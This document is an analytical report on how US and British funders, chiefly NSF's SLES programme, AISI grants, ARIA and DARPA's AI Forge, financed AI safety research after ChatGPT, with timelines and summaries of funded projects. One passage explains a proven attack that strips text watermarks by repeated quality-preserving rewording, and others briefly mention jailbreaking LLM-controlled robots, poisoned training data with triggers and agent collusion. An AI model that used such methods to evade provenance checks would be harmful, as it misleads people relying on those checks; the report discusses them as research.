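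Régis and Papernot justified safety research in much the same way as Kyle. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said. CIFAR made a similar claim about businesses, citing studies in which doubts about AI's safety had discouraged Canadian companies from using it.

### Had governments already decided to spend the money?

A sceptic could say that the summits only gave politicians an occasion to announce money they had already decided to spend. Canada fits this view best, because its money came from the ordinary budget process. The £100 million behind AISI also fits, because the British government had committed it months before Bletchley and before Sunak announced the summit. The Australian and American pledges in San Francisco probably fit too.

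South Korea's pledge and the British grants are harder to explain in this way. The British government did not mention a grants programme when it founded AISI in November 2023, yet it announced one at the next summit, in Seoul, months before researchers could apply. AISI may already have been planning the grants without saying so. A budget paper or internal proposal from early 2024 could show whether the summit prompted the grants or was only the occasion for announcing them.

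It is also unclear whether the £8.5 million was new money. Ministers did not say where it came from, and it was small enough for AISI to have paid it from its existing funding. If it did, the Seoul summit did not increase British spending on AI safety, but may have moved some of it from AISI's own laboratory to outside researchers. The public promise also made the money harder to take back. The programme had received no applications when Kyle inherited it, and he could have dropped it with little harm to anyone except the researchers waiting to apply.

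## Why do research funders respond so slowly?

NSF began the talks on SLES in about February 2022, and the first projects started roughly 20 months later, in October 2023. Most of that time passed before NSF published the call. Peer review, in which outside experts judge each proposal, and the paperwork that followed took only about four months, though people often blame peer review for this kind of delay.

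### Finding the money

US federal agencies plan their budgets long before they spend them. The fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. For fiscal year 2023, which covered the first half of SLES, agencies sent their requests to the White House budget office in autumn 2021. President Biden sent the combined request to Congress in March 2022. Congress passed the final budget in late December, almost three months after the fiscal year began.

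ChatGPT appeared two months into fiscal year 2023. Agencies had already submitted their budget requests for 2024, so the first budget they could plan from the start with ChatGPT in mind was for fiscal year 2025, which began 22 months after the release.

NSF did not need to wait that long for a programme as small as SLES. Congress gives the agency most of its research money in one large account, and managers have a lot of freedom to move funds between subjects. The budget cycle is a much bigger obstacle to a programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

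A late federal budget can affect the timing of even a small research program, because agencies on temporary funding tend to avoid new commitments. Biden signed the 2023 budget on 29 December 2022, and NSF published the SLES call 60 days later. NSF has not said that it was waiting for Congress, but such a wait would explain the date at least as well as the release of ChatGPT does. Congress was even later the following year. NSF's 2024 budget became law in March 2024, almost two months after the second SLES deadline, and was about 8% smaller. NSF had promised the $20 million for SLES only "subject to availability of funds".

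In Britain, the Treasury usually sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. The spending review of October 2021 covered the three years from April 2022 to March 2025, so the settlement still had 28 months to run when ChatGPT appeared. Researchers generally like long settlements because they make a four-year project less exposed to annual political arguments. But a funder with a new priority must take money from an old one or persuade the Treasury to provide more. Ministers found £100 million for the Taskforce in the middle of the settlement, so funding can come quickly if the government wants it enough, but a research council official with the same idea would probably have had to wait.

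### From draft to research

Once a funder has the money, its staff draft the call and get other parts of the organisation to approve it. Each partner adds people who must agree, and SLES involved three NSF divisions as well as the donors. Nobody involved has said how much of the year was negotiation and how much was waiting for replies.

Researchers then need time to apply. A SLES proposal included a project description of up to 15 pages, a budget, a data management plan and a list of everyone involved. Teams from several universities also had to coordinate their paperwork. Applicants had 88 days from publication to the first deadline, but some probably had less. HigherGov, a commercial database of government funding, dated NSF's posting to 21 March, 66 days before the deadline. NSF (2023) held a webinar for applicants on 5 April, 51 days before proposals were due.

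NSF usually aims to decide on proposals within six months, but warns that large proposals and those from new grantees may take longer. That target covers only the time until a division director accepts or rejects the programme officer's recommendation. A separate office then checks the finances and legal terms, and only its officers can commit the government's money. Researchers who hire someone because a programme officer sounded encouraging on the phone therefore do so at their own risk.

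Research also takes time to start after a grant is won. American universities mostly admit doctoral students once a year, to start in late summer. A professor whose grant began in October 2023 had just missed that year's intake and had to rely on existing students, hire a postdoctoral researcher or wait until 2024. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reported that one SLES team had set aside its first year for development and planning, and hoped to be experimenting with electric cars and small drones by the third.

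### The two timelines

The table compares the first SLES round with AISI's systemic safety grants. The SLES start date, 1 October 2023, comes from the project record for Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*. The AISI start date, 5 February 2025, is the planned one.

| Stage | SLES, first round | AISI grants, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 365 days of negotiation | At least 146 days, from the Seoul announcement to the opening |
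| Time to apply | 88 days | 42 days |
| Deadline to first project | 128 days | 71 days |
| Total | About 581 days | At least 259 days |
| Length of a project | Up to 3 or 4 years | Up to 1 year |

Negotiation took about 63% of the total time for SLES, and review and administration took 22%. AISI also spent more time on preparation than on anything else, even counting only from when ministers announced the money. AISI was faster than NSF at every later stage, partly because its grants were smaller and its application process was simpler.

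The end of the fiscal year may have affected NSF's speed more than the difficulty of the review did. In the first round, NSF had about four months between the deadline and 30 September, and at least one project started on 1 October. In the second round, it had more than eight months and was slower. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a $1.5 million project, started on 30 August 2024, 227 days after the deadline. The late budget may have delayed the second round, and we can't tell from one project how long the others took. But both projects started near the end of a fiscal year, which is consistent with officials working to that date.

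### If ChatGPT had started a programme

If an NSF official had thought of a new safety programme on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and each stage had taken as long as it did for SLES, NSF would have published the call at the end of November 2023. Proposals would have been due in late February 2024, and the first projects would have started in early July.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one of the first papers from SLES, acknowledged a SLES grant about 11 months after the first projects began. It surveys a statistical method that the team and others had already been developing to put limits on a learned component's errors. The grant may therefore have paid for a few months of writing without being the reason the ideas exist.

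The project that Arizona State shares with Michigan and Ohio State is probably a better guide. *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported on it about 17 months after it started. By then the team had two conference papers accepted and a journal article under review, all about drones that can touch or bump into things without crashing. The team had also developed a learning algorithm that accounts for rare bad outcomes, but still listed testing it on the drone as a next step.

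If first papers took 11 to 17 months from July 2024, they would have appeared between June and December 2025, two and a half to three years after ChatGPT's release. A team on the Illinois schedule would have started its main experiments in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the model behind the original ChatGPT several times.

This estimate could easily be wrong by six months or more, mainly because the negotiation might have gone faster with chatbots in the news. If the negotiation had taken three months rather than twelve, the first papers would have appeared between September 2024 and March 2025. Using AISI's timings for every stage up to the start of research gives July 2024 to January 2025, but this is optimistic because the 146 days began after AISI had decided to offer grants and chosen people to run them.

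Researchers who wanted to respond to ChatGPT did not have to wait for a new programme, because SLES was nearly ready when ChatGPT was released. They could submit a proposal within 177 days of the release. NSF announced the Harvard project on generative AI 11 months after the release. SLES, which ChatGPT did not prompt, therefore funded chatbot research well before a programme created in response to ChatGPT could have.

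### Old money as a new response

On 4 May 2023 the White House announced $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes. Vice President Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic the same day to discuss the risks of AI. NSF called the institutes part of a wider federal effort on "AI-related opportunities and risks". Anyone reading the news that week could reasonably have thought the funding was a response to ChatGPT.

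The money came from an NSF call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), published on 8 October 2021, almost 14 months before ChatGPT was released. NSF asked for short preliminary proposals by 14 January 2022 and full ones by 13 May, and expected to spend $140 million on seven awards. The White House announced the same number of institutes and the same total 573 days after the call was published. Five other government bodies and IBM were partners in the call, which continued a programme that had already created 18 institutes.

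The subjects were old too. NSF had asked for two institutes on education and one each on cybersecurity, the links between AI and the brain, climate-smart farming, decision making, and trustworthy AI. Trustworthy AI was the closest to safety, and the call listed "AI safety, security, and privacy" among many relevant research areas. But the call was not dedicated to AI safety, since a team could also win up to $20 million for research on farming.

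Officials had some basis for saying the institutes would help with the risks of AI, since at least one institute plausibly would. The announcement is misleading only as evidence of what prompted the spending, because researchers had submitted their full proposals more than six months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT could have influenced the final selection, but its clearest effect was to make the institutes more newsworthy.

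A minister who wants to respond to an event within a week cannot design a research programme in that time, but can probably find one that is about to make awards and present it as the response. The safest way to establish when such a programme began is to look up the original call for proposals, because press releases rarely mention it.

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set a more realistic deadline for NSF. It gave the agency 540 days to set up at least four more institutes, slightly less than the previous round had taken.

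### The date of the SLES announcement

NSF announced the first SLES awards on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed that order and the day before the Bletchley summit began. The announcement on NSF's website is undated, but NSF's news feed lists it under that date, and the Benton Institute's news digest included it in the next day's edition (*NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, 2023).

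The order and the summit cannot have prompted the awards. The Arizona State project had officially been running for 30 days, and NSF had planned to pay for the first round from the fiscal year that ended in September. The project at Augusta and Nebraska, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, started later, on 1 December, but it had gone through the same competition.

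The executive order and the summit may well have influenced the date of the SLES announcement. NSF could have announced the winners at any time in October, and it chose a week when reporters were already writing about AI safety. The day before, NSF (2023) had issued a statement on the executive order, describing itself as the main federal investor in non-defence AI research, so its press office was paying attention to the order. However, the SLES announcement does not mention the order or the summit, and a month is a fairly normal time to spend collecting summaries from 11 teams. The timing may be a coincidence, but I think it is more likely that officials saw a good week to publish.

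### Faster ways to pay

NSF has two kinds of small grant that avoid most of this process. In 2023, a RAPID grant could provide up to $200,000 for a year of urgent research, and an EAGER grant up to $300,000 over two years for untested but potentially important ideas. Researchers contact a programme officer, then send a short proposal, which NSF staff can approve without outside reviewers. NSF used RAPID grants heavily for research on COVID-19 in 2020.

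A RAPID grant would have suited a study of how students used ChatGPT in their first term with it, because nobody could collect that information later. It would have been much less suitable for proving that a hospital robot will not hit people, because that work takes years and is no more urgent one month than the next. The money for the first SLES round could have funded about 54 RAPID grants at the maximum amount, but NSF would have had to manage dozens of short projects, and most of the money would have gone to researchers who knew which official to call.

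Money from outside the government can also speed up a funder's response. An official can more easily persuade colleagues to back a programme if a donor is offering $5 million than if the whole sum must come from the agency's budget. But agreeing the donor's terms takes time. Co-funding may have brought SLES forward by years, if NSF would not otherwise have created it, while also adding months to the preparation. NSF has no similar programme without donors for comparison.

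The British government chose another method for the Taskforce, saying it would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Officials normally need approval from several levels of government for each large decision. With delegated authority, ministers agree a budget and a purpose in advance, then let a small group make the decisions. The Vaccine Taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine.

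The Foundation Model Taskforce was also fast, and had a research team less than five months after Hogarth became chair. But it did this by hiring people, and AISI's later grants were much slower despite delegated authority. The comparison with vaccines is also limited, because the Vaccine Taskforce was buying a product, and trials could show within months whether it worked. It is much harder to tell whether AI safety research has succeeded, so a small group with a large budget could go wrong for longer before anyone noticed. Delegation also makes the choice of chair more important, and the government said that measures to manage Hogarth's possible conflicts of interest would apply from his first day.

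### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

Britain also has an agency designed to avoid the usual grant process, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows DARPA's model. It hires programme directors for a few years, and each chooses a problem, designs a programme and decides what to fund. Directors can seek advice from outside experts but do not need a panel to agree. ARIA was not a response to ChatGPT either, since ministers promised £800 million for it in March 2020, though they did not formally establish it until January 2023.

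In autumn 2023, ARIA announced David Dalrymple as one of its first programme directors. He designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme worth about seven times as much as AISI's grants. It aims to use AI to produce mathematical evidence that another AI system is safe to use for a particular job. Researchers would first build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen there. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that it meets the specification. A separate program would check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it.

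The proof would be only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the model left out the effect of a heatwave on power lines, a plan could pass the check and still cause a blackout. The same limitation led NSF to require SLES applicants to state their assumptions explicitly.

ARIA opened its first Safeguarded AI call in April 2024, about seven months after it announced its directors. That was faster than the SLES negotiation, but Parliament had created ARIA partly for speed. ARIA probably spent some of that time turning one person's ideas into a programme that others could apply to.

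Ideas can spread faster than funders can award grants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues), which appeared in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, described the general approach behind this kind of programme. In the acknowledgements, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark said that they had learned at Bletchley how similar their plans were, and that this was "a key causal factor" in the paper. The four already had jobs and ideas, and mainly needed to talk to one another.

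The disadvantage of ARIA's method is that it depends on the director's judgment. Dalrymple could be wrong about the value of mathematical proof for AI safety, and a panel with different opinions might have spread the £59 million over several approaches. It is also harder for outsiders to find out how ARIA made its decisions, because Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act.

### In defence of slowness

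Some delay is useful because outside reviewers can notice that an experiment will not work or has already been done, and they make it harder for officials to reward their friends. A long application period also helps researchers who have heavy teaching loads or no grants office. More than 300 applicants met AISI's six-week deadline, but it probably favoured teams that already had partners and a half-written proposal.

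NSF has sometimes chosen to move more slowly. In its 2021 call for AI institutes, it gave researchers more time and added a round of preliminary proposals. It expected this to improve the final proposals and save effort for teams with little chance of winning. Each institute could receive up to $20 million, so I find that reasonable.

Peer review is less accurate than its defenders sometimes suggest. In a 1981 study, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had a second set of experts review 150 proposals that NSF had already judged. They concluded that a proposal's success depended about half on its quality and half on which reviewers it happened to get. This is a reason to improve review or make it cheaper, but not a very strong argument for letting one official decide, since officials would presumably disagree with each other just as much.

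Slowness may also protect research from fashion. If NSF had written a call in December 2022 entirely about ChatGPT, it might have paid for three years of work on the mistakes of one early chatbot. Instead, it asked how any learning system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, which is still a good question. However, a slow process can also leave a funder's rules behind researchers' interests. SLES excluded research on adversaries under a plan from 2022 or early 2023. At the grantees' workshop two years later, one of the four discussion groups was about attacks and defences. Alur and colleagues included among their open questions how to protect AI agents and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had come out only the month before.

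Alur and colleagues also argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that the unsolved problems need long-term research. If they are right, governments should mostly fund that research and can leave urgent tests of new models to bodies like AISI. But long-term research still has to finish in time to be useful. The Arizona State project runs until September 2027, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release, and AI has changed a great deal since the team wrote its proposal.

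These arguments mostly justify the roughly seven months that SLES applications and review took. They do much less to justify the year before the call. Funders could avoid a similar delay by keeping a safety programme permanently open, as NSF already did for computer security, so that researchers could respond to a new development by submitting a proposal. NSF instead planned only two deadlines for SLES, and the second passed in January 2024.

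## What did the first awards pay for?

The first SLES awards mostly paid for research on robots, vehicles and other physical machines. Only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI, and there is no sign that the share rose in the second round, when applicants had known about ChatGPT for more than a year. AISI's grants supported a different kind of work, much of it on how hospitals, courts and workplaces cope with AI.

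### The 11 first-round projects

The table groups projects by the kind of system they aim to make safe if NSF named one in its summary, and otherwise by technique. NSF named neither for the joint Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, so the table lists it under robots, because the team planned to test its methods on them. Each project counts once.

| Subject | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | 5 | Princeton: a supervisor that can overrule a robot. Illinois and South Carolina: a backup for learned controllers. Pennsylvania and Berkeley: linking design with monitoring after release. Virginia: stress tests for driverless cars. Nebraska and Augusta: verification of autonomous systems |
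| Reinforcement learning with guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State. Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard. UCLA and Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Detection of unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and both projects on it also involved robots. The Michigan group worked with drones, and the Pennsylvania group's talk at the grantees' 2025 workshop was about "vision-based robot learners". Counting these two and the power project, eight of the 11 projects were about physical machines. NSF did not give the size of each award when it announced them, so these eight may have received a larger or smaller share of the money than their number suggests.

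### Watermarks

Harvard's project looked for ways to check systems like ChatGPT with mathematical assurance. At the workshop, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard presented a proof that one proposed check, watermarking, cannot fully work, in a talk the University of Pennsylvania listed as "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking".

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. For example, a developer might use a secret key to make a model slightly more likely to use certain words, so that anyone with the key can recognise its text. A watermark is *strong* if nobody can remove it without making the text noticeably worse.

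The proof assumes an attacker who does not know the key but has two tools. One makes small random changes to a text, such as rewording a sentence. The other judges whether the result is still as good an answer to the original prompt. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the text barely depends on the original and is close to a random choice from all the good answers, most of which have no watermark.

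The detector cannot flag such texts often without also flagging texts that people wrote themselves. If it wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000, it will flag the attacker's texts only slightly more often than that.

The argument assumes that small changes can lead from one good answer to most of the others. This is plausible for an essay but not for an arithmetic problem, whose answer leaves little room for a watermark anyway. The attacker also needs a reliable judge of quality, which should become easier to find as AI improves. Zhang and his colleagues tried the attack on three published text-watermarking methods and removed all three watermarks with little loss of quality. Weaker watermarks that survive copying and light editing are still possible.

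The result matters to any government that hopes to label AI-generated text reliably, but it is weak evidence of what SLES achieved. The researchers published it in November 2023, within days of NSF's announcement, so the grant could have paid for very little of the work. The result also concerns a deliberate adversary, which NSF had excluded from the scope.

### Unfamiliar data

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still label a fox as one or the other, often with high confidence. The Wisconsin project, led by Sharon Li, aims to make systems detect such cases. Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar data is difficult because developers do not know in advance what the system will encounter.

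Li's group uses the unlabelled data that a system meets after its release. If a fraction π of this "wild" data is unfamiliar, its distribution is

P(wild) = (1 − π) × P(familiar) + π × P(unfamiliar).

Nobody knows which images belong to which part. In 2024 the group published SAL ("separate and learn"), a method that first makes a rough guess and then learns from it.

The guess relies on each image's gradient, which is the change that training on the image would make to the network's weights. SAL computes this for each wild image, treating the network's own answer as correct, and subtracts the average gradient of the familiar images. Unfamiliar images tend to leave large remainders that point in a shared direction. SAL finds the direction in which the remainders are largest overall and scores each image by the square of its remainder along that direction. It marks images with high scores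 as possibly unfamiliar, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell them from the labelled familiar images.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 wild images are unfamiliar, and SAL flags 900 of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. Of the 1,350 flagged images, 450 are mistakes. The group proved that SAL misses few unfamiliar images and wrongly flags few familiar ones if there is enough data and the two kinds of image differ enough. SAL also did better than earlier methods in tests on standard image collections.

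The proof covers the kinds of unfamiliar data that appear in the wild sample. A detector trained on foxes may still miss an X-ray, so SAL only partly solves NSF's problem of "unknown unknowns".

### Learned controllers

Naira Hovakimyan's team at Illinois and South Carolina tries to make a car safe even if nobody can verify the neural network that drives it. The team uses an older engineering design called Simplex, in which a simple, well-understood controller serves as a backup. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) explains that the backup takes over whenever the car is at risk of crossing a safety boundary. Engineers then need to verify only the backup and the switch.

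Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If switching to the backup takes 0.1 seconds, the switch must begin at least 42 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 82 metres. If the switch still began at 42 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

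The team therefore wants to update the boundary from data. It also uses adaptive control, which compares the car's actual motion with the predicted motion and quickly corrects the difference. If engineers know how large the disturbances can get, they can prove that the car stays within a certain distance of its planned path. This region around the path is the "guaranteed tube" of the project's title. Before the award, Hovakimyan's group had combined Simplex with adaptive control in a system that switches between models to keep a self-driving car at a safe speed. They proved that the car's forward and turning speeds approach the targets the system sets for the road conditions.

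The "conformal" in the title of Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project refers to conformal prediction, a statistical method that Lindemann and colleagues surveyed in 2024. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will walk. Engineers record its worst error in each of *n* trial runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, they take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot's worst error on the next run has at least a 95% chance of being no larger, so the robot can plan to stay 0.6 metres further from people.

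This works for any network because it uses only the errors. But the new run must come from the same conditions as the old ones. If the new margin changes how a robot drives, people may walk differently around it, and the guarantee then no longer strictly applies. *Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's report, called probabilistic methods "brittle" when conditions change and warned that they can miss rare events. Worst-case proofs account for rare events but are hard to apply to large networks. The Nebraska and Augusta team is trying to make such proofs easier by compressing networks, according to its progress slides for *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

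### The second round

The second deadline was in January 2024, more than 13 months after ChatGPT's release, so applicants had plenty of time to turn to language models. Award records, university announcements and the workshop talks point to ten second-round projects, though there may be others. The only evidence for three of them is that their leaders spoke as SLES investigators and no first-round project matches their talks.

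Only one of the ten awards was mainly about language models. Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of Illinois received $800,000 to measure when such models are unsafe. Existing measures often rely on people to label a model's answers, which is slow, and the labellers may disagree. Zhao and Zhang proposed using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. A researcher could ask a model the same medical question in several ways and measure how far apart the answers are. A model can be consistently wrong, so the team also planned to compare answers with documents from the internet.

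Six of the other projects are about robots, vehicles and similar systems. The University of New Hampshire's project is about robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home. At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang's project tests and repairs driverless-car software in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems. A Delaware team pointed out that a car can be unsafe even when its neural network is right, because the hardware may develop a fault or the operating system may deliver a decision too late (Peng, Shi and Yang, in *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*).

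The share of projects on generative AI fell from two in 11 to one in ten. The numbers are too small for the fall to mean much, but ChatGPT clearly did not turn SLES into a programme about chatbots. If NSF spent the planned $10 million on the second round, the Illinois project received 8% of it. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether few language-model researchers applied or many applied and were rejected. The counts may also understate interest in language models, because researchers had begun to use these models to control robots. One poster at the workshop was called "Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots".

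Alignment was more visible in the second round. In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown (2025) presented his project at the University of Utah under the heading "The Alignment Problem". He studies robots that infer what people want from demonstrations or other feedback. In earlier work, his group had a robot estimate whether it had seen enough demonstrations by tracking all the goals that could explain them.

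In the green-square example, if every demonstration ends on a green goal square, "reach the goal" and "reach a green square" explain the demonstrations equally well. A robot that considers both goals can work out that it might do badly if the square changes colour, and ask for another demonstration. This works only if the true goal is among those it considers. The grant was fairly small, at $439,425 over three years, according to Brown's CV.

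Two more projects show how broadly NSF's reviewers interpreted safety. Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *No Bad Surprises*, want robots to follow social and ethical norms so that, for example, a self-driving car does not swerve dangerously to avoid traffic cones. Zhang (2025), in *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, studies how people change in response to an algorithm. Her example is people who manipulated their data to qualify for a welfare programme. A system can pass every test before release and later become less reliable because people have learned how it works.

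### AISI's 20 grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first grants mainly to research on AI in society, as it had intended. Going by the project titles and the themes AISI listed, about ten of the 20 projects concern a profession, industry or public service. Six are about the behaviour or security of AI systems themselves, and four are about disinformation or privacy. The grouping is debatable, since a project on AI agents in telecoms could go in either of the first two groups.

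The first group includes projects on AI in clinics, courts, investment and dangerous industrial sites. Carl Macrae of Nottingham planned to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London led a project on what workplaces need in order to deal with systemic risks. Neither project could have won an SLES grant without adding a learning-enabled system and a way to check its safety.

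Four of the six technical projects were about AI agents, including how they compete and cooperate. AISI was interested in whether agents might learn to collude without being designed to. In an Oxford project, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang planned to apply Chang's philosophical idea of *parity* to the choices AI systems make. Two options are on a par when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find them on a par. If the careers were exactly equal, an extra £1 in salary would settle the choice, but it doesn't. Most AI systems give every option a score, so they cannot represent such a choice and may confidently pick an option when they should ask a person.

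The organisations were more varied than NSF's grantees, though universities still led most of the projects. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, led the project on language models in clinics, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, was a partner in another.

### Did academics relabel their existing work?

The first part of Larks's 2022 prediction was that academics in neighbouring fields would relabel existing work as AI safety. Comparing the grantees' projects with their work before the call tests this.

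Most grantees had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which fit the prediction. The organisers of the 2025 workshop thought this left gaps and invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to fill them.

Several grantees were also continuing earlier research. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke about safe learning for drones and other autonomous systems in 2017 (*Safe Learning in Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*). Eight years later, her group's SLES talk was about computing the conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. The usual calculation needs equations for the aircraft's motion, but Choi, Chuang and colleagues aimed to work directly from recorded flights (*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, 2025). Hovakimyan's SLES project builds on the adaptive control she described in *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation*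 (2021). Li's group had used wild data to detect unfamiliar images by 2022, and Brown's slides cite his own 2021 paper on checking whether an AI system shares human values.

The grants did pay people to continue what they were doing, but it would be fairer to say that NSF adopted a label the researchers were already using than that the researchers relabelled their work. Tomlin and Hovakimyan were calling their work "safe learning" years before SLES existed, and Brown was already writing about alignment.

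A better example for Larks is a second-round project at Georgia Tech and Cornell, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Its abstract begins with almost the same sentences as NSF's call, including the criticism of "pointwise" testing. The project uses control theory and formal methods, and the Georgia Tech investigator already specialised in "safe/assured autonomy". Copying a funder's language is common and does not make the research bad, but it shows how easily an established research programme could be described in NSF's terms.

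Another is an $800,000 Illinois project on graph neural networks, which learn from networks such as links between people or bank accounts. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defined safety as "performance assurance against hazards", where hazards are disturbances and changes in the data. Machine learning researchers have long called this robustness. The university's announcement, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024), called the money an "AI-Safety program grant". The project fits NSF's call, but a researcher worried about losing control of advanced AI would probably not have made it a top priority.

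These cases cover only a few of the 21 known projects, and grantees with a long record in safety are the easiest to check. A proper test would compare every grantee's publications for several years before and after the award.

NSF's supporters have a good reply to the first part of the prediction. One aim of the call was to bring established fields into AI safety. It asked for a new research community and for the kind of evidence that control theorists know how to produce, so supporters can see grants to people from those fields as a sign that the call worked. NSF also brought these researchers together with people who study language models, which private grants to existing alignment researchers would have been less likely to do.

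Despite the reply, the second part of the prediction, that the research would do little about the dangers of very capable AI, could still be right. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledged that strong mathematical limits on the behaviour of large language models are hard to set in practice. Formal verification is also difficult for properties such as honesty, because nobody can write them as an equation.

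Some of the ideas could still transfer. A company could adapt Simplex by having a weaker but better-understood model take over when a powerful AI agent behaves suspiciously. But a car's backup works because engineers can calculate when braking will still prevent a crash. Nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent calculation for an agent with access to a company's email and bank accounts, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone.

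## Did the first calls lead to continuing programmes?

Both countries were still funding AI safety research in 2026, but through new programmes rather than their first calls. NSF closed SLES after the two planned rounds. DARPA and NSF jointly announced the next comparable American programme in 2026, and it had a military purpose. AISI funded one phase of systemic safety grants and then started other programmes, the largest on alignment.

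### The end of SLES

NSF now lists SLES as an archived funding opportunity, with no third deadline and no successor. There is no sign that NSF, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures proposed a third round. They had announced only $20 million over two fiscal years, so SLES ended roughly on schedule.

Some grantees may have expected the call to continue. In *Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 workshop's report, Alur and colleagues called the 2023 and 2024 competitions its "first two iterations". They did not ask for a third, but they argued for a broader research programme that would bring formal methods researchers together with machine learning theorists, developers of foundation models and people who study how humans use AI.

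Some of their proposals would have been hard to fit into SLES. They wanted research on poisoned training data, such as when someone tampers with a robot's data so that a special signal later makes the robot do harm, but NSF had excluded work on adversaries. They also wanted new statistics for medical AI. A clinical trial tests a fixed product, but a hospital may retrain a model whenever new patient data arrive, and it cannot run a new trial every month.

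The second SLES deadline passed in January 2024, a year before Donald Trump returned to office. For a third deadline in January 2025, NSF would have had to invite proposals while Joe Biden was still president. The dates therefore do not support blaming the change of president for the end of SLES. The cut to NSF's 2024 budget may have discouraged a third round, or the partners may have finished what they had agreed to do.

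The new administration made it harder for NSF to start anything similar in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and the next month Littman told Baek that work his colleagues had spent "basically two years" following up was "more or less taken off the table". The order was less than 15 months old when Trump revoked it, so Littman was either rounding up or including earlier preparation. Revoking it did not cancel SLES, because NSF had chosen the first winners before Biden signed the order.

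The bigger effect was probably on staff. Littman said he no longer knew which of his priorities were still valid, because new problems came up every day. NSF was about to interview candidates for his job when a federal hiring freeze stopped the process, and he expected to leave in July without a replacement. He hoped to use his remaining months to write a guide to NSF's AI work and teach colleagues about the subject. He did not mention SLES. His account helps explain why NSF did not design a successor in 2025, but not why SLES had no third round.

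### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025, six months after discarding its predecessor's policy on safe AI, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the plan mainly as an attack on "onerous regulations". But the administration also used the plan to tell DARPA to lead a safety research programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", according to the programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Interpretability means working out why a model behaves as it does. Control means keeping a system within limits and correcting it when it strays, and adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks.

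DARPA's partners were NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA named no university researchers among the participants, though universities were to do the work.

DARPA and NSF announced the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026. They published 15 research challenges and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute, according to DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). Each university could send only one response, and DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130.

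By August, 129 institutions had joined the programme's forum, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the online portal. They included 12 of the 15 universities that had shared in the first SLES awards. Because the forum had so many members, this overlap is better evidence that institutions generally wanted research money than that SLES had built a community.

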